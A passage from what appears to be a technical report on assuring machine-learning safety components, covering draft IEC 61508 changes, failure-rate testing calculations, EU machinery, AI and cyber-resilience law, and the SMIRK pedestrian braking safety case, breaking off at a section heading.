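IEC circulated drafts of the third edition for voting in February 2025. The drafts adopt the three classes of TR 5469 as "software technology classes" and add their definitions to Part 4. Under the draft of Part 1, the standard applies to Class I software as it does to any other software. It applies to Class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of TS 22440, a planned technical specification. The draft contains no provisions for applying the standard to Class III software.

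According to a note, safety integrity levels can also apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. This is reasonable, because a processor ages in the same way whatever it calculates, but a buyer could wrongly take a processor's SIL 3 certification as evidence that the network running on it is fit for a SIL 3 function.

The drafts did not agree with each other. IEC's draft of Part 3, which contains the software requirements, states that it applies to Class I, then lists Classes II and III after a semicolon without a verb. This could mean that Part 3 covers all three classes or that a phrase excluding the last two is missing, but neither reading matches Part 1.

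The final text may have resolved this, but IEC's summary of the 2026 version of Part 1 does not state the terms for each class. According to the summary, the scope includes "clarification" on AI, human factors and security, limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis, and otherwise refers to external guidance. The summary therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the 2025 conditions on AI. IEC has also made changes that affect learned components indirectly. It has clarified the traceability requirements in Part 2 and revised the annex in Part 7 on software "proven in use", which concerns evidence from past operation.

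The standard was still in development two days after the final vote closed in November 2026. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects publication in early 2027, according to its undated page *Standards Development*. The page gives early 2026 as the date of the draft that IEC circulated in February 2025, so the forecast may rest on an old timetable. Early 2027 is still plausible for a standard at this stage.

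TS 22440 is further behind. According to BSI, experts from the AI and functional safety committees are writing it together. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists Part 1, which will contain the requirements, as a project running since February 2025. BSI's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will give examples, and the comment period on its committee draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026. None of the three parts appears to have been published by early December.

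If the 2025 terms are kept and IEC publishes first, developers of a Class II network will have a standard that depends on an unfinished document, TS 22440. They could work from a draft of it or construct their own argument. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, supports the second option. It explains that British authorities accept an argument from first principles where no established standard exists, and proposes ten "pillars" for such an argument, including data, security and human factors. It also warns that following the guidance alone may not satisfy the law.

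### Security in the third edition

The third edition still includes malevolent actions in the hazard analysis and leaves the precautions to other standards. The 2025 draft of Part 1 requires this analysis for every relevant phase of the safety lifecycle, which partly makes the change that Ladkin requested in 2019. The draft also describes protective measures as "essential" if a security assessment has identified a reasonably foreseeable risk. The scope summary of the 2026 text omits that sentence, though it may remain elsewhere in the standard.

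This division usually works for a conventional controller. The hazard analysis might find that an intruder could rewrite the shutdown program, and IEC 62443 then offers measures to control access to the engineering workstation. For a learned controller, the analysis should also identify the printed pattern in the aisle and the altered training records. IEC 62443 can help protect the records while they are on a company's network, but it does much less about the pattern, which reaches the controller through a camera that is working as intended.

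TR 5469 discusses this gap but imposes no requirements and excludes the control of malicious action from its scope. BSI promises "general considerations" in TS 22440 on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system, at least in the part with examples. Unless the part with requirements goes further, a developer could comply with every document and record the pattern as a hazard, yet still have no standard that specifies how well the network must resist it.

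### How many hours of testing?

If engineers cannot rely on prescribed development methods, they might measure the failure rate directly. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT).

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁷, a tester needs a period so long that a system with exactly that rate would get through it without a failure only 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives

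T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3.0 / 10⁻⁷ = 3 × 10⁷ hours.

| Claimed rate of dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One robot running continuously | 1,000 robots running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁵ (SIL 1) | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| Below 10⁻⁶ (SIL 2) | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 years | 4 months |
| Below 10⁻⁷ (SIL 3) | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Below 10⁻⁸ (SIL 4) | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 years | 34 years |

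A single dangerous failure raises the SIL 3 requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁷ hours. That figure assumes the engineers leave the software unchanged, which is unlikely after a dangerous failure.

Retraining weakens the claim because the earlier hours belong to a different function. Some of those hours might still count if the engineers recorded every input and can replay the recordings through the new network. Suppose that over 3 × 10⁷ hours the old and new networks disagree once every 10,000 hours. Specialists could feasibly review the resulting 3,000 cases. If the new output is safe in all of them, most of the old evidence carries over. But the new network must not have been trained on the recordings, or it may do well on them only for that reason. Replay also cannot show what would have happened next, since a robot that brakes earlier will receive different images a second later.

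Functions that rarely have to act need far less testing, because engineers can count demands instead of hours. The reactor's shutdown function was allowed to fail on at most 0.002 of demands. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a network meets this limit, engineers would have to test it on about 3 / 0.002 = 1,500 independent runaways without a failure. No plant could provide that many, but a simulator could. TR 5469 expects developers to validate the simulator against real measurements before they rely on it.

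### For and against statistical evidence

The best argument for statistical evidence is that it measures what the network does. The conventional route infers a low failure rate from careful work, and there is little experience to support that inference for trained networks. A network with fixed weights is also easy to test in bulk, because a computer can run millions of images through it overnight. TR 5469 acknowledges that no test gives a hard upper limit on the error rate, but a tester can calculate a confidence limit for a given distribution of inputs. The report also allows statistical evidence in the justification of Class III technology, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that no sufficient methods are known for that class.

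Engineers can also combine testing with other safeguards. If a conventional monitor independently blocked 999 of every 1,000 dangerous commands, the network could issue such commands at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and still reach the SIL 3 limit. Demonstrating that rate would take 3 × 10⁴ failure-free hours, which 100 robots could complete in under two weeks.

The most serious objection is that the confidence limit holds only if the test inputs resemble those in service. Ten thousand consecutive video frames of one empty aisle amount to little more than one test. TR 5469 links test sets to the hazard analysis to make them more representative. Every hazardous scenario should have test data, and the data should cover reasonable variations and be large and diverse enough. The results should also stay stable when irrelevant details change.

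Tests cannot cover every combination of operating conditions. If ten conditions such as lighting, posture and clothing have four possible values each, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. One suggestion is to cover every pair of values instead. There are only 720 pairs, and each scene includes 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen scenes could cover them all. A failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a kneeling worker in dark clothes under a broken lamp, could still go undetected.

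Testers can include more of the rare and dangerous cases, as TR 5469 advises, but then the raw error rate no longer describes normal operation. Suppose the truck's network fails on 2 per cent of encounters with kneeling workers and on 0.001 per cent of all others. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a kneeling worker, the network fails about 12 times per million encounters. If one test image in ten shows a kneeling worker, it fails about 2,000 times per million images. A safety calculation should use only the first rate, which depends on an estimate of how often the truck encounters kneeling workers.

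Statistical evidence therefore seems most useful for functions that are rarely called on, or for a network behind an independent safeguard. At SIL 3 and above in continuous operation, few developers have a large enough fleet, or keep their software unchanged for long enough, to collect this evidence.

None of the calculations applies to an attacker, who does not draw inputs from the distribution the testers used. A pattern that would appear by chance once in a billion years of operation will almost certainly be absent from 3 × 10⁷ hours of testing, but an attacker can print it and hang it in the aisle, where the truck will encounter it on every trip.

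## European machinery law: safety and security in one conformity assessment

A company that wants to sell a warehouse robot in Europe must show before the first sale that the robot complies with the law, so it cannot wait for TS 22440. From 20 January 2027, that law will be the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which covers attacks as well as accidents. It replaces a directive from 2006 that did not mention attackers.

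Manufacturers show compliance through a conformity assessment. They check the machine against the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Regulation, compile a technical file, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. For some products, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national government, must also examine the design.

Suppose an autonomous mobile robot carries bins through a warehouse where people walk. A neural network finds people in the robot's camera images, and an ordinary program brakes the robot when someone is too close. The network's weights stay fixed after training. The robot receives orders by radio, and a supervisor watches the fleet from a control room.

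### Corruption, malicious attempts and learning

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III covers protection against corruption. Connecting another device to the machine must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for compliance and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show at any time which safety software it contains, and must collect evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not.

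The robot's critical data clearly include the network's weights, but it is less clear whether they include the training images, which never leave the developer's premises. If the manufacturer excludes the images, the robot remains vulnerable to data poisoning.

Section 1.2.1, on the safety and reliability of control systems, requires them to withstand external influences, "including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. This wording is not limited to attacks over a network. A printed pattern that hides a person from the camera is an external influence, and a manufacturer would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable, because researchers have published such patterns for years.

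The same section requires that errors in the control logic do not lead to hazardous situations. A network that sometimes misses people cannot satisfy this by itself. If the state of the art cannot meet an objective, Annex III only requires the manufacturer to come as close to it as possible. For the robot, that probably means adding an independent safeguard such as a laser scanner.

The risk assessment sets the limits of each safety function. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The robot could therefore learn better routes in service, but not a shorter safety distance. Autonomous machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" must also stay within their defined task and movement space, allow people to correct them at all times, and keep data on their safety-related decisions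 for a year.

Autonomous mobile machines also need a fenced zone, devices that detect people and obstacles, or both. The supervisor may use the remote link only to start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and the machine must perform its safety functions by itself whatever the supervisor orders. These safety rules also limit what an intruder can do with a stolen supervisor account.

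### When a notified body must examine the robot

Part A of Annex I lists products that a notified body must always examine. It includes safety components with self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches" and machinery with such systems built in. For the machinery, the notified body examines only the built-in system. Part B includes protective devices that detect people. The Machinery Expert Group (2026) confirms in draft minutes that manufacturers of Part B products may assess their own products only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to conform to the requirements that the standard covers.

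The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The certification company Intertek (2025) points out that the term could cover only systems that continue to learn after deployment, or also the far more common systems that learn only beforehand. The assessment of the robot's fixed network depends on which meaning applies and on who sells the detector.

| Origin of the person detector | If "self-evolving" includes fixed networks | If it does not |
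|---|---|---|
| A supplier sells it separately as a safety component | Part A: notified body | Part B: notified body, unless harmonised standards cover everything |
| The robot's manufacturer builds it in | Part A: notified body for the detector | Not listed: the manufacturer assesses itself |

The text supports both readings. Annex III refers to the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour after sale, which suggests learning in service. However, products are included in Part A if they pose a serious potential risk and also meet a further criterion, such as missing standards or uncertain methods of risk assessment, and a fixed network can fit these criteria just as well. The broader reading therefore seems to serve the Regulation's purpose better. It also avoids the odd result in the bottom right cell, where a manufacturer escapes outside examination by not selling the detector separately.

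The *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, include a sheet on the two Part A entries. According to IBF Solutions, the Commission planned to publish its guide to the Regulation in the last quarter of 2026. IBF Solutions lists only draft chapters so far.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence from 2024, is more specific about learned components than section 1.2.1. High-risk AI systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and their instructions must state their accuracy. They must be resilient to errors and faults, for example through redundancy or a fail-safe plan. Where appropriate, they must also have measures against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial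 inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The printed pattern is an adversarial input, a type of attack that section 1.2.1 covers only by implication.

But Article 15 no longer applies directly to the robot. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It moved machinery to a section of the AI Act's Annex I whose products are subject to only a few of the Act's articles. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by the EU's legislators. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amendment. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

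In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, KAN, which represents occupational safety interests in German standardisation, describes the change as a late amendment that was contentious for a long time. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the change should spare manufacturers from carrying out separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine.

Trade unionists object to the interim period. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker, with no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find out why. The Machinery Regulation's one-year record would partly solve this, but the duty to keep it applies only to self-evolving systems, and the data may be used only to demonstrate conformity when an authority asks.

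The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, so Article 15 would not have applied to the robot before then. This limits the protection lost in the interim period. The greater risk is that the Commission will act late. Article 15 would have taken effect automatically, whereas a delegated act has no effect until the Commission adopts it and Parliament and the Council have had time to object.

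The definition of "self-evolving" can also affect whether a detector counts as high-risk. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a safety component in a machine is high-risk only if the law requires a third-party assessment. The delegated acts will cover high-risk systems, so a detector that does not need assessment by a notified body may also avoid the new AI requirements. Ståhl and Romani warn that narrowing the definition of a safety component further could have a similar effect on AI-supported braking. The Digital Omnibus defines a safety component to include any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to people, which covers the robot's person detection.

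### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, applies to almost any product with a data connection, including the robot. It requires a cybersecurity risk assessment, secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, and security updates, and the product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it is sold. The manufacturer must list the software's components and deal with vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years. If attackers exploit a vulnerability, the manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of finding out.

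The three laws take effect at different times. The Cyber Resilience Act's dates are those set in 2024.

| Date | What applies to the robot |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for the new AI requirements, if the detector counts as high-risk |

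The Machinery Regulation requires a robot sold in March 2027 to resist foreseeable malicious attempts, months before the Cyber Resilience Act's design requirements apply to new units.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets the Act's requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided that its declaration of conformity demonstrates the required level of protection. Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery, so the robot's manufacturer can use this provision only if the delegated acts preserve it.

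### The robot's technical file

The Machinery Regulation requires a file that contains, among other things:

- a description of the robot and its intended use, with drawings and instructions
- a risk assessment that lists every applicable requirement, the measure that meets it and any remaining risk
- the standards or other specifications applied, and the results of tests and calculations
- for safety functions that depend on sensor data, a description where appropriate of the system's capabilities and limitations, its data, and how the manufacturer developed, tested and validated it

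An authority with good reason can also demand the source code or programming logic of the safety software. The Regulation requires source code to be "unambiguous and understandable to humans", and the braking program meets that definition but the network's weights do not. An inspector assessing the person detector will therefore depend mainly on the last item in the list.

The manufacturer can make a single declaration of conformity for several laws, and much of the supporting evidence applies to more than one of them.

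| Evidence | Use under the Machinery Regulation | Use under another law |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of software and weights against changes, with a log | Section 1.1.9, and the five-year record of safety software versions in 1.2.1 | Cyber Resilience Act: integrity and logging |
| Analysis of attacks that could disable braking | Malicious attempts in section 1.2.1 | Cyber Resilience Act: risk assessment |
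| Detection tests with varied postures, clothes and lighting | Person detection and control errors | AI Act, Article 15, through the delegated acts: accuracy and robustness |
| Trials with printed patterns | Malicious attempts in section 1.2.1 | AI Act, Article 15, through the delegated acts: adversarial inputs |

The Cyber Resilience Act and the Machinery Regulation overlap only partly. An attack that copies the robot's video matters under the Act but may not affect the risk of injury. According to a recital in the Act, complying with it may help manufacturers meet sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation, but they have to demonstrate this. Under the Regulation, manufacturers can also use certificates from recognised EU cybersecurity schemes to show that they meet the requirements those certificates cover.

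*Towards an approach for assuring machinery safety in the IIoT-age* (Kivelä, Golder and Furmans, 2018) describes a conflict between patching and recertification in connected machines. The same conflict arises between the Cyber Resilience Act and European machinery law. The Act requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities without delay, but if a notified body has approved the robot's design, it must also approve changes that could affect conformity, which may include a retrained network. Keeping the communication software separate from the person detector would at least let the manufacturer patch the communication software without reopening the detector's approval.

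A warehouse owner who retrains the network takes on the manufacturer's legal duties if the manufacturer did not plan the change and the added risk requires new protective devices and a modified safety control system for the robot.

### What counts as enough

The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Safety of machinery* (2023), or TS 63074, connects the legal requirements to the measures in IEC 62443. It identifies the threats and vulnerabilities that could stop a machine's safety-related control system from keeping the machine safe. It also covers how each of IEC 62443's seven groups of basic security requirements, such as authentication, system integrity and restricted data flow, could affect that control system. For example, flooding the robot's radio link with traffic falls under resource availability, and the designer has to check that the robot can still brake without the link.

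A clause added since the 2019 version addresses protection against corruption, the subject of section 1.1.9. It covers multi-factor authentication, network architecture, portable devices, wireless communication, remote access and direct physical connections. An annex gives examples of what device suppliers, machine manufacturers, integrators and users should tell each other. The annex is useful because the robot's manufacturer does not control the warehouse network.

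TS 63074 excludes deliberate rewiring and physical bypassing of the control system. The printed pattern involves neither, so these exclusions do not cover it, but none of the countermeasures listed in the specification would stop it. TS 63074 is also a technical specification, not a harmonised standard, so following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

In April 2026 the Commission was still preparing its first decision to cite standards under the Machinery Regulation, and in August EUROGIP reported that none on AI was available. Until such standards exist, the manufacturer may rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act, but those are also late, and the Digital Omnibus cites the delay as a reason for postponing that Act's requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability,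 to take the state of science and technology into account. The robot's manufacturer therefore has no agreed limit on how many people per thousand the network may miss, and no agreed minimum for how long specialists must search for a harmful pattern.

### Assurance cases instead of SIL rules

In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) argue against providing such answers by extending the SIL tables with techniques for machine learning. Their proposal comes from ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI, and they discussed it with experts from industry, accident insurers and standards committees.

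A new table should be as effective for a network as the old one is for ordinary software at the same SIL, but the standards don't quantify how effective the old measures are. Adler and Klaes add that learned classifiers commonly make errors in one in 10 to one in 1,000 cases, even after developers apply many of the usual measures. If the robot meets ten people an hour and fails to detect one in 1,000, it misses someone every 100 hours on average. If each miss is dangerous, that is 1,000 times the SIL 1 limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

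They propose an assurance case for each system. The manufacturer first shows that conventional software could hardly do the job, then limits the consequences of errors through measures such as plausibility checks, and only then argues that the network's probability of failure meets a target and is as low as reasonably practicable. The argument also makes assumptions explicit. For instance, a supplier's infrared detector may work only if a worker's body heat is detectable through clothing, so the warehouse may have to restrict what people wear. Measurements in service can then test such assumptions.

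The main objection is that manufacturers would lose predictability. A company working from a checklist knows in advance what it has to do, but with an assurance case, one notified body might accept an argument that another rejects, and the company might learn this only after building the robot. Adler and Klaes report that there are no agreed criteria for accepting a case and no reliable way to calculate confidence in one. They also concede that checklists can be faster and cheaper, that suppliers may have to reveal trade secrets, and that very few people are expert in both safety and data science.

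These costs would fall most heavily on small manufacturers. A fixed table of techniques would make the workload predictable, but nobody knows how safe a learned detector would be after its developers had applied every technique in the table. Adler and Klaes suggest a compromise in which the law fixes the first steps of the argument and requires manufacturers to prove the resulting claims. The Commission could do this in the delegated acts due by 2028. Manufacturers can already use an assurance case to organise the technical file, since the Machinery Regulation requires them to explain how they meet each requirement when they do not apply a harmonised standard.

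## A learned pedestrian braking system under the road vehicle standards

SMIRK is a learned system that brakes a car before it hits a pedestrian, and its complete safety case is public. A group of Swedish research institutes and companies built it for a driving simulator and released the code, images and test reports. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the work and warns against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle. The safety case covers accidents in great detail but leaves out attacks, because the road vehicle standards cover them in separate documents.

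### How SMIRK decides to brake

A radar tracks objects ahead of the car, and an ordinary program calculates how soon the car will reach each one if neither changes speed or direction. If that time is less than four seconds, the program sends the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector, YOLOv5s, a small version of a widely used open-source network, with about 7.5 million weights. The detector draws a box around anything that resembles a pedestrian and gives it a confidence score. SMIRK ignores boxes that score below 0.448.

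A second network, an autoencoder, then checks whether the object in the box resembles its training data. It compresses the image to about 3 per cent of its size and tries to rebuild it, which it does quite accurately for similar images and badly for others. SMIRK compares the copy with the original and rejects the object if the mean squared error exceeds 0.004. It then ignores the rejected object in all later images. SMIRK skips this check for objects within 10 metres, where the results were unreliable. If the object passes, a few simple rules screen out impossible detections, such as flying pedestrians. If it passes those too, SMIRK brakes at full power.

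When SMIRK rejects an object, it does not brake, and the driver stays in control. A chemical reactor's protection system can shut the process down in case of doubt, but a car has no equally safe default. The hazard analysis for SMIRK treats "ghost braking" (braking for something that is not a pedestrian) as potentially fatal and almost impossible for the driver to counteract. A missed pedestrian is rated more severe but easier to control, on the assumption that the driver is paying attention and can still brake.

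SMIRK's operating conditions are deliberately limited to a single-lane country road with clear markings and open fields on both sides, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and a top speed of 70 km/h. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

### What the safety case claims

The case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a process that the University of York published in 2021. Its six stages together produce 34 pieces of evidence and argument.

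| AMLAS stage | What the developers must justify | SMIRK's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Which safety requirements the learned component must meet | A hazard analysis that identified missed pedestrians and ghost braking |
| 2. Requirements | How those translate into measurable targets | Limits on misses and false detections, reviewed in a formal inspection |
| 3. Data | That the images are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with cones, cubes and similar shapes |
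| 4. Learning | The choice of network and settings | A development log and tests on 139,526 images |
| 5. Verification | That the network meets the targets on data its developers never used | Tests by a separate team on 208,884 images |
| 6. Deployment | That it still works inside the complete system | 38 scenarios in a simulated car, repeated with small random changes |

For verification, Borg and colleagues rely on tests, since they consider mathematical proof less mature for a network this complex.

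The top claim is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its assigned safety requirements within the operating conditions. This claim rests on the assumption that the requirements are correct, which the developers support with the earlier hazard analysis. It is therefore narrower than a claim that the car is safe for pedestrians, and under AMLAS it is meant to form one part of a larger safety case.

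Borg and colleagues give security a low priority because the standard they followed, ISO 21448, excludes deliberate attacks. Their argument therefore does not show whether a printed pattern would defeat the detector, and they list attacks on the network as future work. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) identifies a gap in AMLAS itself, which does not fully cover systems that keep learning in service. This gap does not affect SMIRK because its weights are fixed.

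### What the tests found

The separate team obtained these results on the verification images:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with familiarity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% as specified, 3% in the test results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

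The detector meets the limit on false detections only with the familiarity check, which reduced them from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. For the last row, the specification allows more than one miss in at most 1 per cent of five-image sequences, but the limit in the test results is 3 per cent. Borg and colleagues count the requirement as satisfied, although SMIRK with the check meets only the looser limit.

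The verification images show a child, a woman in business clothes and a male construction worker, and most of the additional misses involve the worker. Nobody in the training images wears work clothes. The detector alone missed the worker in 54 images, but SMIRK with the check missed him in 2,600. For the woman, the number rose only from 74 to 87. The check apparently treats unfamiliar clothing as a sign that the object is not a person, and construction workers often work next to traffic.

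The overall miss rate therefore depends on who is on the road, just as the warehouse truck's depended on how often it met kneeling workers. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) base their reliability estimates on this dependence in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. With the check, SMIRK misses the worker in about 3.8 per cent of images and the woman in about 0.13 per cent. If one adult in 100 is a construction worker, the average miss rate is about 0.17 per cent. Beside roadworks where half the adults are workers, the same software has a miss rate of about 2 per cent.

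In the simulated car, SMIRK started to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. It avoided 23 of the collisions. In one of the other two, the car was travelling at 16 m/s when a pedestrian ran towards it from 20 metres away, and it hit the pedestrian at almost full speed. This still counts as a pass, because the requirement is to start braking. SMIRK never braked for any of the other objects. The 25 scenarios come from 2,430 possible combinations of distance, speed, angle and appearance, and include every pair of values. Counting the repeats with random changes, SMIRK succeeded 50 times. Even if these were a random sample of real encounters, the results would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6 per cent.

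They are not such a sample, because the simulator contains only what its scripts put there. Borg and colleagues note that this particularly limits the non-pedestrian examples. They also gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every other shape a different one, so the tests provide little evidence of how well a real radar would work.

### Four standards for one missed pedestrian

Suppose a car maker wants to develop a system like SMIRK for real roads. Four documents divide the possible causes of a missed pedestrian roughly as follows.

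| Document | Subject | How it could apply to SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | A memory fault alters the detector's weights, or a programming error makes the time to collision too long |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficient performance without a fault | Everything works as built, but SMIRK rejects the construction worker |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks | An intruder replaces the detector's weights during a software update |
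| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components | The training images contain no work clothes, and nobody required them |

The learned part of the system fits ISO 26262 poorly. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reviewed the 75 software techniques in the standard's 2011 edition. Of the 34 that apply to individual software units, about 40 per cent did not apply to learned components at all. For example, a rule against reusing variable names has no equivalent in a network's weights. Some techniques, such as testing at boundary values, worked without changes, while others, such as walking through the code with colleagues, needed adaptation.

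Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 state the purpose of each technique, such as making a design easier to understand, so that developers could achieve it by other means. They also argued that it may be impossible to specify completely what a pedestrian looks like, but that developers can still write partial specifications, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall. SMIRK's rule about flying pedestrians is a partial specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) went through the software part of the standard requirement by requirement and proposed adaptations and additions. The 2017 figures are mainly of historical interest, since ISO published a new edition in 2018 and has dealt with machine learning largely in separate documents.

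ISO 21448, a full standard since 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or unusual clothing, that lead a fault-free system to behave dangerously. They test the known dangerous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and modify the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

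ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) starts with assets, such as the braking software or the messages that carry its commands. Engineers work out what damage would follow if somebody compromised an asset, which attack paths could lead to that and how feasible each path is. Feasibility can depend on the time, expertise, knowledge, equipment and opportunity an attacker needs. The impacts that engineers rate include harm to people's safety, so the safety engineers should also receive the results.

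ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification from 2024, complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to a network that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. ISO 26262 still covers the conventional parts, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models. The estimator did not need ISO 21448 because it has no complex sensors. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the recommended inputs for AI safety requirements, which include the safety requirements for the AI system, a definition of its input space, safety analyses and any insufficiencies that appear in operation. The case of the construction worker could enter the process through a safety analysis or as an insufficiency found in operation.

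According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that error rates for the AI component have already been derived from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. The paper finds that nobody can yet take this for granted for cars that drive themselves under some conditions and ask the driver to take over when needed. Developers can easily skip this step even for a simpler system such as SMIRK. SMIRK's target of detecting 93 per cent of pedestrians comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, not from a tolerable number of deaths. Borg and colleagues confirmed in tests that SMIRK could reach this target.

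### Wear, insufficiency or attack?

Suppose a car with such a system fails to brake for a road worker, and investigators trace the failure to a pattern on the worker's jacket. The pattern could have come from fading and dirt, it could be an ordinary design that the developers never tested, or somebody could have printed it to deceive cars. The camera might record almost the same image in all three cases.

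Under ISO 26262, nothing has malfunctioned, because the jacket, even if worn out, is not one of the vehicle's electronic components. The same is true of a damaged lane marking. The standard would apply if a failing image sensor in the car had contributed.

ISO 21448 covers the faded jacket and the untested design because both are triggering conditions. Engineers could collect more images of work clothes or relax the familiarity check, which would cause more ghost braking. Restricting the operating conditions would be harder, because a car can't measure whether a jacket will confuse its detector and its maker can't control what people wear on public roads. By contrast, the confidence estimate that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) designed for a self-parking car in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* changes with fog, rain, light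 and speed, all of which a car can measure.

If somebody printed the pattern on purpose, ISO/SAE 21434 applies instead of ISO 21448. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, treating any deliberate manipulation of inputs as a security concern. But an analysis that begins with a list of assets can easily overlook the jacket, because the attacker never touches the car. Analysts have to list the detector's ability to recognise people as an asset, and revise the attack feasibility rating if a working pattern appears online. Specific guidance has been slow to arrive, and *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) listed ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, as still under development in April 2025.

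ISO/PAS 8800 applies in all three cases, whatever caused the pattern, because the detector is an AI component. It can guide the work on training data and robustness, but the developers need a target from another source.

Both teams could dismiss the pattern for defensible reasons. The safety team may accept the risk because the pattern would hardly ever occur by chance, and the security team may find no compromised asset. A joint session using a method like SAHARA could expose this gap, but someone must still be responsible for the problem. The team that applies ISO 21448 seems best placed to handle the detector's weakness, because it already has to deal with accidental patterns and has the images and test tools. The security team should supply deliberate patterns for those tests and watch for new ones after the car is on sale. The car maker also needs a rule against dismissing a pattern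 because it is rare in ordinary traffic if an attacker could easily reproduce it.

SMIRK's familiarity check would not help with the jacket. The check examines only objects that the detector has found, so it never runs if the pattern hides the worker from the detector. If the detector does find the worker, the check may reject them because the pattern is unfamiliar. Either way, SMIRK does not brake, even though the radar has detected an object on a collision course. One remedy would be to warn the driver or brake gently whenever the radar and the camera disagree. The developers would then have to analyse the ghost braking this could cause.

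### Do printed patterns defeat whole vehicles?

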